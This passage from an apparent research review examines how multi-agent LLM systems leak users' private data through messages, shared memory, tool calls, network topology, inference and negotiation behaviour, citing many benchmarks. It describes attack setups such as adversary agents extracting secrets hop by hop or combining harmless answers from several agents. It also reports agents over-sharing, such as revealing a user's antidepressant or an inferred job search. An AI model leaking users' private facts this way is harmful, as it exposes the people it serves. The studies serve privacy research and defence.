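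Because a clean schedule can hide such lapses, the researchers examined the notes an agent gathers before deciding, the messages between agents, and memory. They tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and told the agents to prioritise privacy and share only the absolute minimum. With a coordinator and one agent per user, Claude Sonnet 5 passed on 12.5% of the facts that the task didn't require, GPT-6 Astra 15.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 18.1% and Kimi K2.5 57.9%. Rates also depended on how the agents were connected. Depending on the model, 84–100% of runs with a coordinator either had a violation or failed to gather a required fact.

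The gap between channels persists in a newer model. With GPT-5.6 Sol and a coordinator, 15.9% of the unneeded facts appeared in messages, but only 8.0% in the notes used for the decision. Adding memory moved the problem elsewhere:

| Memory | Messages per run | Required facts gathered | Hidden facts available to a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 58.9% | 11.0% |
| Private to each agent | 12.3 | 54.3% | 10.1% |
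| Shared | 5.7 | 66.4% | 34.8% |
| Private and shared | 6.1 | 65.5% | 36.5% |

With shared memory, agents could look up facts instead of asking for them. They sent fewer than half as many messages, and the share of unneeded facts in those messages fell from 15.9% to 12.0%. But more than a third of the facts that at least one user shouldn't know were now available to such a user, almost all of them in the shared store, even though agents had instructions to save only what everyone was allowed to see. Someone who examined only the messages would have missed this and concluded that shared memory improved privacy. Much of this leakage is exposure only, because a fact counts once a wrong user's agent can read it, whether or not the user ever learns it.

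Models were much better at withholding facts unrelated to the task. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of unrelated personal facts, but 35.7% of private details attached to something relevant, such as the patient's antidepressant. It also passed on 42.9% of facts that only looked relevant to the decision.

Some of the visibility violations are debatable. Many of the labels came from a language model playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and human annotators agreed with the visibility labels in 80.6% of the cases they checked. The scenarios are also synthetic. Memory lasted for only one run, so *PiSAs* doesn't measure what happens when a clinic's agents remember one patient while serving the next.

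### What an outsider can recover

Storing data in an agent's memory leads to unauthorised disclosure if an outsider can extract it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, measured how often an attacker could do this by sending queries and reading whatever the system made visible. For each query, they compared the set of private items that the system retrieved for its own use (*U*) with the set that the attacker could recover (*V*). An item in *U* but not in *V* has been exposed inside the system without leaking to the attacker.

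The researchers used two systems with memory, one that retrieved documents, and one that called tools. They tested each system with five models (MiniMax-M2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.5-plus, DeepSeek and GPT-4o), sending 30 attack queries and repeating the experiment five times. The ranges below show the lowest and highest averages among the models.

| Source or channel | Queries that recovered at least one item | Queries that recovered every retrieved item |
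|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool arguments | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the attacker | 37–100% | 36–100% |

Memory was the easiest to extract. Retrieved documents leaked often but seldom completely, and the results for tools depended heavily on the model. The test systems were small, and the document and tool versions held only five private items each, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real clinic. The researchers also read 200 outputs by hand and found 12 that revealed private information but that a search for exact matches had missed.

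The tool channels leaked in at most 6.7% of queries once Huang and colleagues removed the wording that asked for private data. In *AgentLeak*, ordinary tasks leaked about as often as attacks. These results can both hold because *AgentLeak* mostly found unneeded data in messages to another agent, whereas Huang and colleagues counted only what an outside user could recover. An agent can over-share with other agents and still reveal little to an outside user who doesn't ask for private data.

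### Why leak rates from different studies don't compare

Comparing *AgentLeak*'s 27.2% for final outputs with the 24–40% that Ngong and colleagues found with other models doesn't show which agents are safer, because the studies used different tasks and different rules for what counts as a leak. Comparisons within one study, such as between messages and outputs, are much more reliable.

Researchers disagree about when a leak begins. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) audits what an agent acquires through its tools as well as what it discloses, across 1,182 cases. By that standard, the patient's assistant may already have failed when it opened the antidepressant note. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) places the start of a leak at outbound writes, the actions that send data out. Its auditing system gives the agent everything it asked to read, unchanged, and can block data only when the agent tries to send it on.

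Leak rates depend just as much on the unit of counting. *AgentLeak* counts a run as leaking if at least one unneeded field appears in a channel, and a typical scenario has about 26 such fields. *PiSAs* reports the share of facts that leak, so a run that leaked one of those 26 fields would score about 4% by its rule.

Repeating a test can also raise the measured leakage rate if a leak in any run counts. Gupta and colleagues ran every scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run, which gave an average appropriateness violation rate of 27.4%. Averaging the same three runs gave 19.7%.

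Violation rates can differ widely between scenarios even when the agents and counting rules are the same. Gupta and colleagues relabelled part of AgentSocialBench, a benchmark about social groups, to fit their own definitions. They ran it alongside their scenarios about assigning software work, using Claude Sonnet 5 and the same arrangement of agents for both. Without a privacy instruction, the appropriateness violation rate was 13% on the social scenarios and 88% on the software ones.

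## What distance and wiring do to a leak

*AgentLeak* tested only one coordinator with one worker, so it couldn't show what happens to a private fact passed through several agents. Other experiments have found that the fact can gradually disappear as each agent summarises and drops details, or can arrive intact at an agent the user has never heard of. The outcome depends largely on whether the agents retell the data to each other or read it from a common record.

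### Recovery by distance

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker can extract from another agent as the distance between them grows. Their test, MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack), uses groups of four to six agents. Only one agent, the target, starts with a synthetic private document, such as an adoption certificate with a child's name, date of birth and identifier. The whole group then works on a harmless question about that kind of document, such as what the identifier is for.

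The group then works for up to ten rounds. In each round, an agent reads its own previous answer, its short memory, and the latest answers from the agents it is connected to, then writes a new answer. A fact can therefore move one hop per round, and only if an agent repeats it. The researchers told the target to be cautious about sharing sensitive information, and the attacker to be curious and gather everything the task required. They avoided an openly malicious prompt for the attacker because it often made the model refuse.

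Leakage is the share of 104 private items that the attacker's final answer states or lets a judge model infer. The table shows leakage for six agents in a line, with the target at one end.

| Hops from target to attacker | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.80% | 13.78% | 5.45% | 7.69% |
| 2 | 13.46% | 8.01% | 0.64% | 5.13% |
| 3 | 6.41% | 5.77% | 0.00% | 0.96% |
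| 4 | 3.53% | 7.69% | 0.00% | 2.24% |
| 5 | 1.28% | 6.41% | 0.32% | 0.96% |

With Llama, each extra hop kept between 36% and 62% of what the attacker recovered one hop closer. The average over the four extra hops is:

> (1.28 / 21.80)^(1/4) ≈ 0.49

So about half survived each additional hop. Results were similar for the same model in a circle of six agents, where recovery was 29.49% at one hop, 15.38% at two and 6.09% at three.

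Among the other models, DeepSeek's rate fell by about half over the whole chain, mostly in the first two hops, and GPT-4o leaked almost nothing beyond its immediate neighbour. These results don't support a general rule of halving. The counts are also small. Three runs of each configuration give 312 chances to recover an item, so Llama's 1.28% is about four items and GPT-4o's 0.32% is one.

Some of the decline at long distances may also come from the experiment's ten-round limit or from intermediate agents dropping the attacker's question, rather than from data getting lost on the way. At five hops, the question needs five rounds to reach the target and the reply needs another five to return, which uses all ten rounds. An attacker with more time might do better.

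### Dense groups and short paths

Averaged over the positions tested, fully connected groups leaked about twice as much as chains with Llama. The results for six agents were:

| Topology | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 25.32% | 18.70% | 4.49% | 4.27% |
| Star with a ring around it | 23.64% | 14.98% | 2.64% | 3.20% |
| Star | 23.18% | 16.35% | 2.24% | 4.06% |
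| Circle | 16.99% | 12.82% | 3.31% | 3.74% |
| Tree | 15.14% | 12.42% | 2.36% | 5.25% |
| Chain | 12.95% | 11.45% | 2.22% | 4.08% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that denser connections increase leakage. For Llama, though, the extra connections seem to matter mainly because they shorten paths. When attacker and target were adjacent in a chain, leakage averaged 25.0%, practically the same as in the fully connected group. In a star, where every message between outer agents goes through a hub, an outer attacker recovered 30.77% from a target at the hub but 12.82% from another outer agent. Adding a ring that directly connected neighbouring outer agents raised leakage between outer agents to 25.32%.

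The ranking is much less reliable for the two GPT models, whose rates are low and close together. With GPT-4o-mini, the tree leaked most.

Leakage rose quickly in the first two or three rounds and levelled off by the third or fourth. These averages mostly reflect nearby pairs, since an attacker five hops away can't receive anything before round five. For agents close to the target, later rounds added little leakage and mostly repeated information the agents had already shared.

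Of the types of data, dates and times leaked most, followed by locations, contact details and organisational identifiers. Names leaked much less, and regulated identifiers such as social security and credit card numbers hardly leaked at all. The topology changed the overall amount of leakage but not this order.

### Retelling does not always lose data

Models sometimes distort a message as they pass it along, as people do in whispering games. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly translate texts and found that longer chains generally distorted them more. But a model can preserve the content very well when that is the goal.

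In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave agents a work brief containing twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and budgets. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to pass on the complete brief. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts were recoverable after six hops with each of the five message formats. If half the facts had disappeared at each hop, fewer than 2% would have remained. Asking each agent to analyse the brief before forwarding it made no measurable difference.

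A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, preserved only 61–82% of the facts, and its results depended on the message format. Between the first and sixth hops, preservation fell by 21.8 percentage points in free prose, but by 4.7 in JSON with a fixed set of fields. Better preservation helps reliability but can harm privacy. Fixed fields may keep a private note out of a message, but a note that does get into a field may travel further than it would have in prose.

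The difference from MAMA probably comes from the agents' goals. No agent in MAMA was assigned to forward the private document, and the target had a reason to withhold it. Zeng's agents were explicitly instructed to forward everything. A customer-service router that hands over the whole original context, as some companies' routers do, is closer to Zeng's setup, so its developer can't count on distance to protect anyone's privacy.

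Agents that summarise fall somewhere in between. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass a short news article along a chain of 100 agents, each instructed to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of 26 tracked details (34%) survived. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the number stayed around nine. Details that had become part of the short version tended to stay there, whereas losing the same fraction at every hop would have kept shrinking the number towards zero.

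The place name survived in every chain, and sums of money also lasted well. Quotations, claims and hedges such as "likely to increase" typically disappeared within one to three steps. This is worrying for privacy because a condition such as "in confidence" may be lost sooner than the fact it protects. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test confidentiality conditions, so this is only an analogy. However, *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a similar problem in workflows, where a restriction that should bind the next agent is no longer binding, even though its subject is still mentioned.

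### More agents, more recipients

MAMA relies on an attacker who asks for information. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) also tests for leaks when nobody is trying to extract anything. It runs 485 scenarios from *AgentLeak* in six arrangements of agents, using the model Qwen3-32B and the orchestration framework LangGraph. Each scenario has one tracked private value and a policy specifying who may receive it. The smallest arrangement has only the two original agents. The larger ones add agents that aren't permitted to receive the value.

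| Arrangement | Runs without an attack in which the value reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four agents, all connected | 45.6% |
| Seven agents, all connected | 44.1% |
| Ten agents, all connected | 44.7% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9% |

The first figure is zero because that arrangement has no added agents. With an attacker inside the group, the rate for the hierarchy rose slightly, to 52.2%. Changing the wiring greatly affected who received leaked information but hardly affected whether anything leaked. The share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure in any channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across every arrangement and level of attack.

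A connected group of ten agents leaked to added agents no more often than a group of four. But the measure counts a run once however many agents receive the value, so it could miss a leak's spread to more of them.

Some of these disclosures might not count as privacy violations in a real system. A clinic that adds an insurance-checking agent would normally decide what that agent may see, and might well authorise it to receive diagnoses. Ogundoyin and Ikram deliberately left the permissions unchanged, so every disclosure of the value to an added agent counted as a violation. The results show how easily data reaches new agents, rather than how often a sensibly configured group breaks its own rules.

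On a separate measure, the value reached at least one unauthorised recipient in 84–86% of scenarios. By the paper's definitions, this share shouldn't exceed the roughly 61% of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure in any channel. The absolute rates therefore deserve some caution, but the comparison between arrangements may still be sound because the researchers used the same method for each.

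As in MAMA, much of the leakage came early in a related test with runs of up to 20 turns. Of the first disclosures in messages, outputs, logs and files, 60.5% happened between the first and third turns. Disclosure was most common when one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, as in "The diagnosis is a slipped disc, correct?" These turns led to a disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for other kinds of turn. The researchers scripted the kinds of turn, so ordinary conversations could have a different pattern. There was no confirmed case in which someone could work out a withheld value from other content, so the leaks were mostly direct disclosures that then spread.

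### Message passing and shared state

The hierarchy has one root agent, two sub-coordinators and four workers, so some agents can receive a message only through an intermediary. To test whether this protected them, Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the experiment in AutoGen, a framework in which agents send each other messages. For each run, they identified the first agent to access the private value and counted the hops between it and the added agents. They then separated runs where at least one added agent was one hop away from runs where all were at least two hops away.

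| Closest added agent | AutoGen: value reached an added agent | LangGraph: value reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| One hop away | 34.0% of 341 runs | 55.9% of 297 runs |
| At least two hops away | 2.8% of 144 runs | 60.3% of 126 runs |

In AutoGen, needing a relay almost eliminated the leak. In LangGraph, it made no clear difference. (The LangGraph columns omit 62 runs in which no agent accessed the value through the channels used for the tracing.)

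The researchers attribute the difference to how the two frameworks move information. With message passing, each agent has to include the value in its own message for the next agent to receive it, and any agent may leave it out. LangGraph, as used in this experiment, kept shared state along the path, so later agents could still access earlier information even if no agent repeated it.

In the physiotherapy booking, a scheduling agent that sends the insurance-checking agent only "afternoons, policy number attached" doesn't disclose the antidepressant. But if both agents work from a shared record of the whole conversation, the insurance-checking agent can see the antidepressant anyway, and adding another agent between them wouldn't prevent that.

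A simple calculation makes the difference clearer. Suppose a value has probability *p* of reaching the first recipient, and each later agent independently passes it on with probability *r*. The probability that it reaches an agent *k* hops away is:

> p × r^(k−1)

In MAMA's Llama chain, *p* was about 0.22 and *r* about 0.49. Information theorists call this shrinkage along a chain contraction. If the value instead goes into a record that every agent reads, the probability is *p* for each of them, however large *k* is. Real agents are unlikely to be this regular, as the other models in MAMA show, but the formula explains why the same long chain can protect the value in one system but not in another.

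The shared-state explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is the only cause. Ogundoyin and Ikram note that the frameworks also differ in how they schedule agents and control execution. The researchers sorted the runs by the path the data took instead of assigning paths at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also found that AutoGen failed to pass information through a required relay at a rate of 8.5% in the hierarchy. Even if that is a share of all 485 runs and every failure fell among the 144 that needed a relay, the failures would affect fewer than a third of those 144. Most of the drop to 2.8% would need another explanation, such as agents choosing to omit the value from their summaries.

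There is other evidence that shared records spread data widely. When Gupta and colleagues added a shared memory to their groups of agents, the proportion of hidden facts available to a user who shouldn't see them roughly tripled. Those agents had to save facts to the memory deliberately, a step that isn't needed in a framework that automatically shares the full conversation.

Such sharing is a normal design option. *Multi-agent Patterns*, part of the documentation for the Strands Agents framework, describes several arrangements. In one, all agents can freely read and modify a shared state object containing the entire dialogue. In another, agents share a working memory with the original request, the task history and knowledge from earlier agents. A third passes each task's output only to the tasks that depend on it, which is much better for a clinic trying to limit who sees a diagnosis.

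A diagram of permitted hand-offs can therefore be misleading. In a Microsoft (2026) framework, a developer defines directed connections between agents, and each agent gets a tool for passing control along its own connections. The same pattern also supports shared context, so an agent that can't take over next because it lacks a connection may still be able to read what the others said.

Developers using LangGraph can also limit what agents share. According to documentation from LangChain, the company that makes it, developers must explicitly decide which messages pass between agents that run as separate parts of a graph. LangChain warns that a poor choice can leave agents with malformed histories or too much context. The warning is about reliability, but the same decision determines how much personal data the next agent receives.

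This helps reconcile the two topology studies. Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical groups, with sensitive agents far from untrusted ones. Their agents could see only their neighbours' latest answers, so distance could limit leaks. The AutoGen results fit this advice, since the hierarchy leaked to added agents in 24.7% of runs, against up to 37.5% for fully connected groups, but in LangGraph the hierarchy was the worst arrangement. Before relying on distance for protection, a developer needs to make sure that data can reach distant agents only through messages.

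Even then, distance protects only the agents at the far end. Those near the source may already have received the data.

### Frameworks, models and types of data

Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran the 485 scenarios in eight frameworks, with the same model, prompts and tools but each framework's own way of coordinating agents. The table shows the share of recorded events, such as messages and tool calls, that disclosed the private value in violation of the policy.

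| Framework | Events with an unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|
| AutoGen | 43.38% |
| LangChain | 25.50% |
| LangGraph | 23.71% |
| CrewAI | 21.01% |
| Semantic Kernel | 0.67% |
| LlamaIndex | 0.50% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.48% |
| Google ADK | 0.29% |

The highest rate is about 150 times the lowest. The gap between the top four and bottom four persisted when the researchers made the model's outputs more random, but the differences within the bottom four are too small to rank them. AutoGen leaked less than LangGraph in the hierarchy but ranks worst here because this table counts events in every channel, while the earlier test counted runs in which the value reached an added agent. Tool inputs and outputs leaked most, and a framework can expose a lot of data there without passing it far.

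A leak rate can be low because agents garble data rather than withhold it. When LlamaIndex runs produced an identifier, name or similar value that the researchers could check, it was correct only 36% of the time, compared with 87% for AutoGen. Garbled data is less of a privacy problem, but it also can't be used to get a patient's insurance approved. However, the researchers found the same division between frameworks when they considered only exact values, so errors don't explain it.

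This table alone isn't a sound basis for choosing a framework. Guo and colleagues used two of the apparently safe ones, OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK, in their own benchmark, AgentCIScope. Depending on the model, agents leaked protected information in 45.0–88.1% of tasks with OpenAI Agents SDK and 79.3–94.4% with Google ADK. These rates aren't directly comparable with the table's, because AgentCIScope counts whole tasks and its instructions encourage over-sharing, but they show that neither framework reliably prevents leaks. With the same model, the differences between frameworks were also far smaller than 150-fold. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks with Claude Code and 43.6% with OpenClaw.

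Changing the model had a large effect in the topology experiment too. Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated it in LangGraph with three more models and measured how often the value reached an added agent in the five larger arrangements. The lowest and highest rates for each model were:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 9.3% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 49.9% |
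| GPT-5-mini | 57.1% | 65.8% |

Every model leaked to added agents in every larger arrangement, but only Qwen showed a marked peak in the hierarchy. For the other three, the presence of added agents mattered much more than how they were connected. Gemini-3.7-Flash did best here, yet it leaked in 93.7% of AgentCIScope's tasks. Those tasks averaged about three protected items each, and a task counted as a leak if any one item reached a prohibited recipient. The researchers had also kept only tasks that made another agent leak. A model's results can therefore differ widely between the two tests even if its behaviour is the same in both.

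The studies agree more on which data agents protect. In the hierarchy, Gemini-3.7-Flash never passed social security numbers, dates of birth or account numbers to an added agent, but it passed on confidential strategies in 27.6% of cases, internal notes in 36.4% and criminal histories in 63.6%. Guo and colleagues found average leakage rates of 17.1% for credit card information and 29.4% for social security numbers, but 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. These results and the near-zero rates for regulated identifiers in MAMA suggest that agents recognise sensitive data better when it looks like a secret. They may be less likely to leak the patient's insurer number than a casual remark about why she can't come in the morning.

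### Why a long run is not a long chain

AgentCIScope also reports a result that might seem to contradict the idea that distance matters. Guo and colleagues sorted each agent's tasks by number of steps and split them into five equal groups. For most agents, the average share of protected items that leaked changed by less than 5% between the shortest and longest runs. They concluded that leakage depends more on how agents decide what to disclose than on run length.

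But each of these runs had only one agent, whose steps were tool calls such as reading an email or editing a document. It never had to explain the task to another agent, which is where the relevant restrictions might be lost. If the patient's assistant searches her calendar 20 times before writing to the clinic, her data has still crossed only one organisational boundary. A booking that reaches the eligibility service through the clinic's two agents may take fewer steps, but it gives three recipients a chance to see her diagnosis.

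The comparison also used different tasks for the short and long runs, so it can't show what would happen if the same task took longer. Repeating a task had a clearer effect. When each agent attempted every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than with a single attempt. An assistant that books physiotherapy every week repeats the task many times, even if each booking involves only a short chain.

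## Private facts inferred from harmless pieces

When an assistant repeats a task, its recipients get more chances to see a private fact stated and more material from which to infer one that nobody stated.

Suppose the patient's health insurer runs three agents, each of which answers questions about its own table. A wellness company sells courses to the insurer's members, and its agent queries all three agents.

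| Insurer's agent | Answer | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Member 4417 is the patient, by name | A name and a number |
| Orders | Member 4417 reorders item 82 every month | An unnamed person buys an unnamed product |
| Catalogue | Item 82 is an antidepressant | A fact about a product |

The member number links the first two answers, and the item number links the last two. The wellness company now knows that the patient takes an antidepressant, although no agent told it directly. If any of the three agents had refused to answer, the deduction would have failed.

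Lahjouji and Colaco call this "composition", because the fact can be inferred only by combining two or more responses. They reserve "inference" for cases where a single response reveals the fact.

### Splitting a secret between agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios on this pattern. Each defending agent holds a table, such as one that links customer numbers to names or to purchases. It knows what kind of table the others hold, but not the contents. An adversary agent questions the defenders one at a time to deduce a secret that appears in none of the tables. The researchers also included harmless targets that require answers from several agents, to measure how much a defence hinders harmless requests.

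The adversary doesn't have to discover whom to ask. The researchers give it a correct plan, which it turns into a list of agents and questions. In one scenario, it wants to know who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense:

1. It looks up the employee numbers for Honolulu flights in its own travel notes.
2. It asks the agent with the payment records how each flight was paid for.
3. It asks the agent with the personnel details for names and departments.
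4. It asks the agent with the approval records whether the trips were approved.

If everyone answers, the adversary learns that Jane Smith in Marketing flew on a company voucher and which manager approved it. The adversary is given the plan, so the results are an approximate upper limit on what an attacker with perfect planning could achieve. An attacker that had to work out the right questions itself would probably do worse.

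The adversary always ran on Qwen3-32B, while the defenders ran on one of three models. The first figure in each cell below is the share of secrets the adversary failed to deduce, and the second is the share of harmless targets it reached.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Reasoning, with a list of risky combinations and past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
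| Reasoning about what the asker could infer | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Agents consulting one another | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With step-by-step reasoning only, the adversary deduced 68.9% of the secrets held by Qwen agents and 65.9% of those held by Gemini agents. Its success rates on harmless targets were the same, so neither model apparently distinguished secrets from harmless information. About a third of the harmless attempts also failed, even though the defenders had no good reason to refuse, so some of the secrets probably stayed hidden only because the adversary made a mistake.

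In the third row, a defender reads the asker's earlier questions, estimates what the asker now knows, and refuses if the asker seems to be collecting a risky combination. This protected most secrets, but the share of harmless targets reached fell by about 12 percentage points with Qwen, 13 with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5.

In the last row, the defenders pool their records of what the asker has requested and received, then vote, and one vote to block is enough. This protected slightly fewer secrets, but with every model it allowed slightly more harmless deductions than plain reasoning did. Even so, the defenders both protected the secret and allowed the matching harmless deduction in only 53–62% of paired scenarios.

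The prompts for these defences name the risky combination, information that a real system might lack. The insurer would have to realise in advance that a product catalogue can expose a member's health, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as it adds tables. Consultation also requires agents to tell each other who asked what. That may be acceptable inside one insurer, but between a clinic and an insurer it would create another flow of patient data. An asker could also keep the pattern out of the pooled record by using a new identity for each question.

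### When an honest agent joins the pieces

An agent can infer a private fact from harmless pieces without any adversary. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant preparing an expense report for the user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a matching lunch, and the contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor. The user has also searched for "non-compete validity". The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in the report.

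The researchers built each of the 1,000 such tasks by starting with a sensitive conclusion, splitting it into two to five clues, and placing each clue in a tool result that the agent also needed for its task. They kept a task only if no single result supported the conclusion. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% with two clues to 93.4% with five.

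The agent needed all of those results, so it had to protect the user by leaving the conclusion out of its answer rather than by reading less. If an agent in a chain includes the conclusion, the next agent receives it directly instead of having to infer it, so the inference leak becomes an ordinary disclosure.

### A search that found no reconstruction

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for such deductions in the 485 scenarios they had used to study topology. They selected material that didn't disclose the tracked private value, then used a judge model to look for signs that someone could recover the value from it. They checked single channels, pairs of channels, and the combined views of two agents.

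| Material examined | Cases | Flagged by the judge model | Confirmed after manual audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 2,954 | 22 | 0 |
| Two channels | 3,195 | 25 | 0 |
| Two agents' views | 172,949 | 503 | 0 |

The audit covered every positive result. In 14 of the 22 single-channel positives, the judge had picked a decoy value. In the flagged channel pairs, both channels typically contained the same wrong value. Of the 503 agent pairs, 443 showed no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60, one agent already had the true value word for word.

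This null result is compatible with the high rates in the other two studies. Patil and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues wrote their pieces to fit together, so they measured how often a model completes a deduction that is known to be possible. Ogundoyin and Ikram used ordinary task traffic, in which nobody had planted matching pieces, so their result also depends on how often such pieces occur. Qiao and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't estimate how common the problem is in deployed systems.

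Whether a secret can be inferred also depends on what kind of secret it is. Ogundoyin and Ikram's tracked values included account numbers and dates of birth, which other facts about a person rarely determine. They also made two versions of each scenario that differed only in the tracked value, so the rest of the source material couldn't show which value was true.

The null result still doesn't rule out reconstruction. Ogundoyin and Ikram audited only the positives, so they would have missed any deduction that the judge model overlooked. The huge number of agent pairs also overstates the strength of the evidence, because all the pairs come from at most 485 scenarios. When *n* independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. Counting scenarios as the trials gives a limit of about 0.6%, which applies only to this corpus and this judge. The researchers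 leave open what a more capable adversary might recover, but in their traffic an attacker would seldom have needed to deduce anything, since most scenarios disclosed the value directly.

### Hints in a single message

An assistant's replies to ordinary requests can let others infer a secret that shapes everyday choices. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a memory containing three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or a low income. The assistant then answered a routine message, such as a hotel booking, that didn't require knowing the attribute. A separate model read the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender. To account for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate at which this model guessed the same attribute when the assistant's memory held no such records.

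The assistants were also told to include only the personal details the recipient needed. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then named the attribute in under 1% of cases, but the reader inferred it in 16–25%. The clues often came from small favours the task didn't require. The assistant might ask a hotel for a fridge to store medication, ask a restaurant to go light on salt, or mention that the user must be back before sundown on Friday.

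The benchmark favours the reader, because it counted a leak if any of five sampled replies revealed the attribute, and the reader knew to look for private attributes. A reply that mentioned insulin counted as an inference leak rather than a direct one because it didn't contain the word "diabetes". Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector, which checked for equivalent meaning, might have classed that reply as a direct disclosure. Some of the apparent disagreement between the studies could therefore come from how they distinguish direct leaks from inferred ones.

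The researchers also removed the attribute's name from the stored records. A tax record, for example, no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed glucose monitors and insulin. This made almost no difference with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had a leak rate of 25.3% with the name removed and 25.2% with it included. Deleting a diagnosis before an agent hands over a file may therefore not reduce leaks if the file still lists the treatment.

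### Clues in behaviour

An agent's actions can reveal private facts even if its messages don't. *SPILLage* tested agents built on GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini on Amazon and eBay. Irrelevant personal details showed up about five times as often in the agents' clicks, scrolling and navigation as in the text they typed. For example, an agent buying glucose test strips for a divorced user might click on a product labelled "Divorce Party".

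Bargaining is especially revealing because a private limit influences every offer. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes an agent that negotiates a health-insurance premium for Alice, who can pay at most $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. Cryptography can hide the limit itself, but the insurer still sees the increases shrink from $250 to $100. If every later increase were also 40% of the one before, the offers would level off at:

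> 2,950 + 100 × (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …) ≈ $3,017

This is within 1% of Alice's real limit.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which the agent's offer in round *t* was:

> oₜ = o₁ + (θ − o₁) × (t/T)^α

Here θ is the private limit, o₁ is the opening offer, T is the maximum number of rounds, and α sets how quickly the agent concedes. Anyone who knows T and α can calculate θ from the opening offer and one later offer. Three kinds of machine-learning model, trained on past negotiations, estimated the limit to within 5% of the range of possible limits in 82–83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed about 10% of the time. Since the simulated agents followed a fixed formula, these rates are weak evidence about language models, whose bargaining may be less regular.

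Rani's defence adds random noise to the offers, with the most noise in the early rounds. It cut the attackers' accuracy to 32–40%, and an attacker that adapted to the noise gained only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 43% longer. The final price rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8% of the private limit. The paper counts this as a gain, but a buyer with Alice's limit would pay about $54 more. The paper's formal privacy guarantee assumes a public ceiling on offers, but the tested version uses the secret limit as the ceiling, so the ceiling itself can reveal the limit.

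Many bargaining agents disclose the user's limit in words, so the other side doesn't have to infer it from their offers. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models and found that they did this in 2–80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Checks of messages and documents would miss a limit revealed only by the pattern of offers. How much the user loses when the limit is known depends on the opponent. Liu's scripted opponent exploited it fully, but Liu notes that current language models often fail to. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that frontier models differ in how accurately they estimate the other side's hidden limit.

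For ordinary tasks, the evidence of behavioural leaks is much weaker. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in a private value and never disclosed it. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two runs in each pair using 33 features, such as counts of tool calls, that contained no part of the value. It was right 56.6% of the time at the fifth turn, but only 50.0%, which is chance, by the twentieth. The same version of each pair always ran first, so the brief signal could have come from the order of the runs, and the researchers didn't count it as a leak. Unlike a price limit, which has to affect an agent's offers, an account number has no obvious reason to change how many tools the agent calls.

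### What a check at each hop can see

Checking a single message can catch a conclusion that an agent has written down, as in the expense report. It can also catch a revealing request, such as the one for a hotel fridge for medication, if the check covers what a reader could infer.

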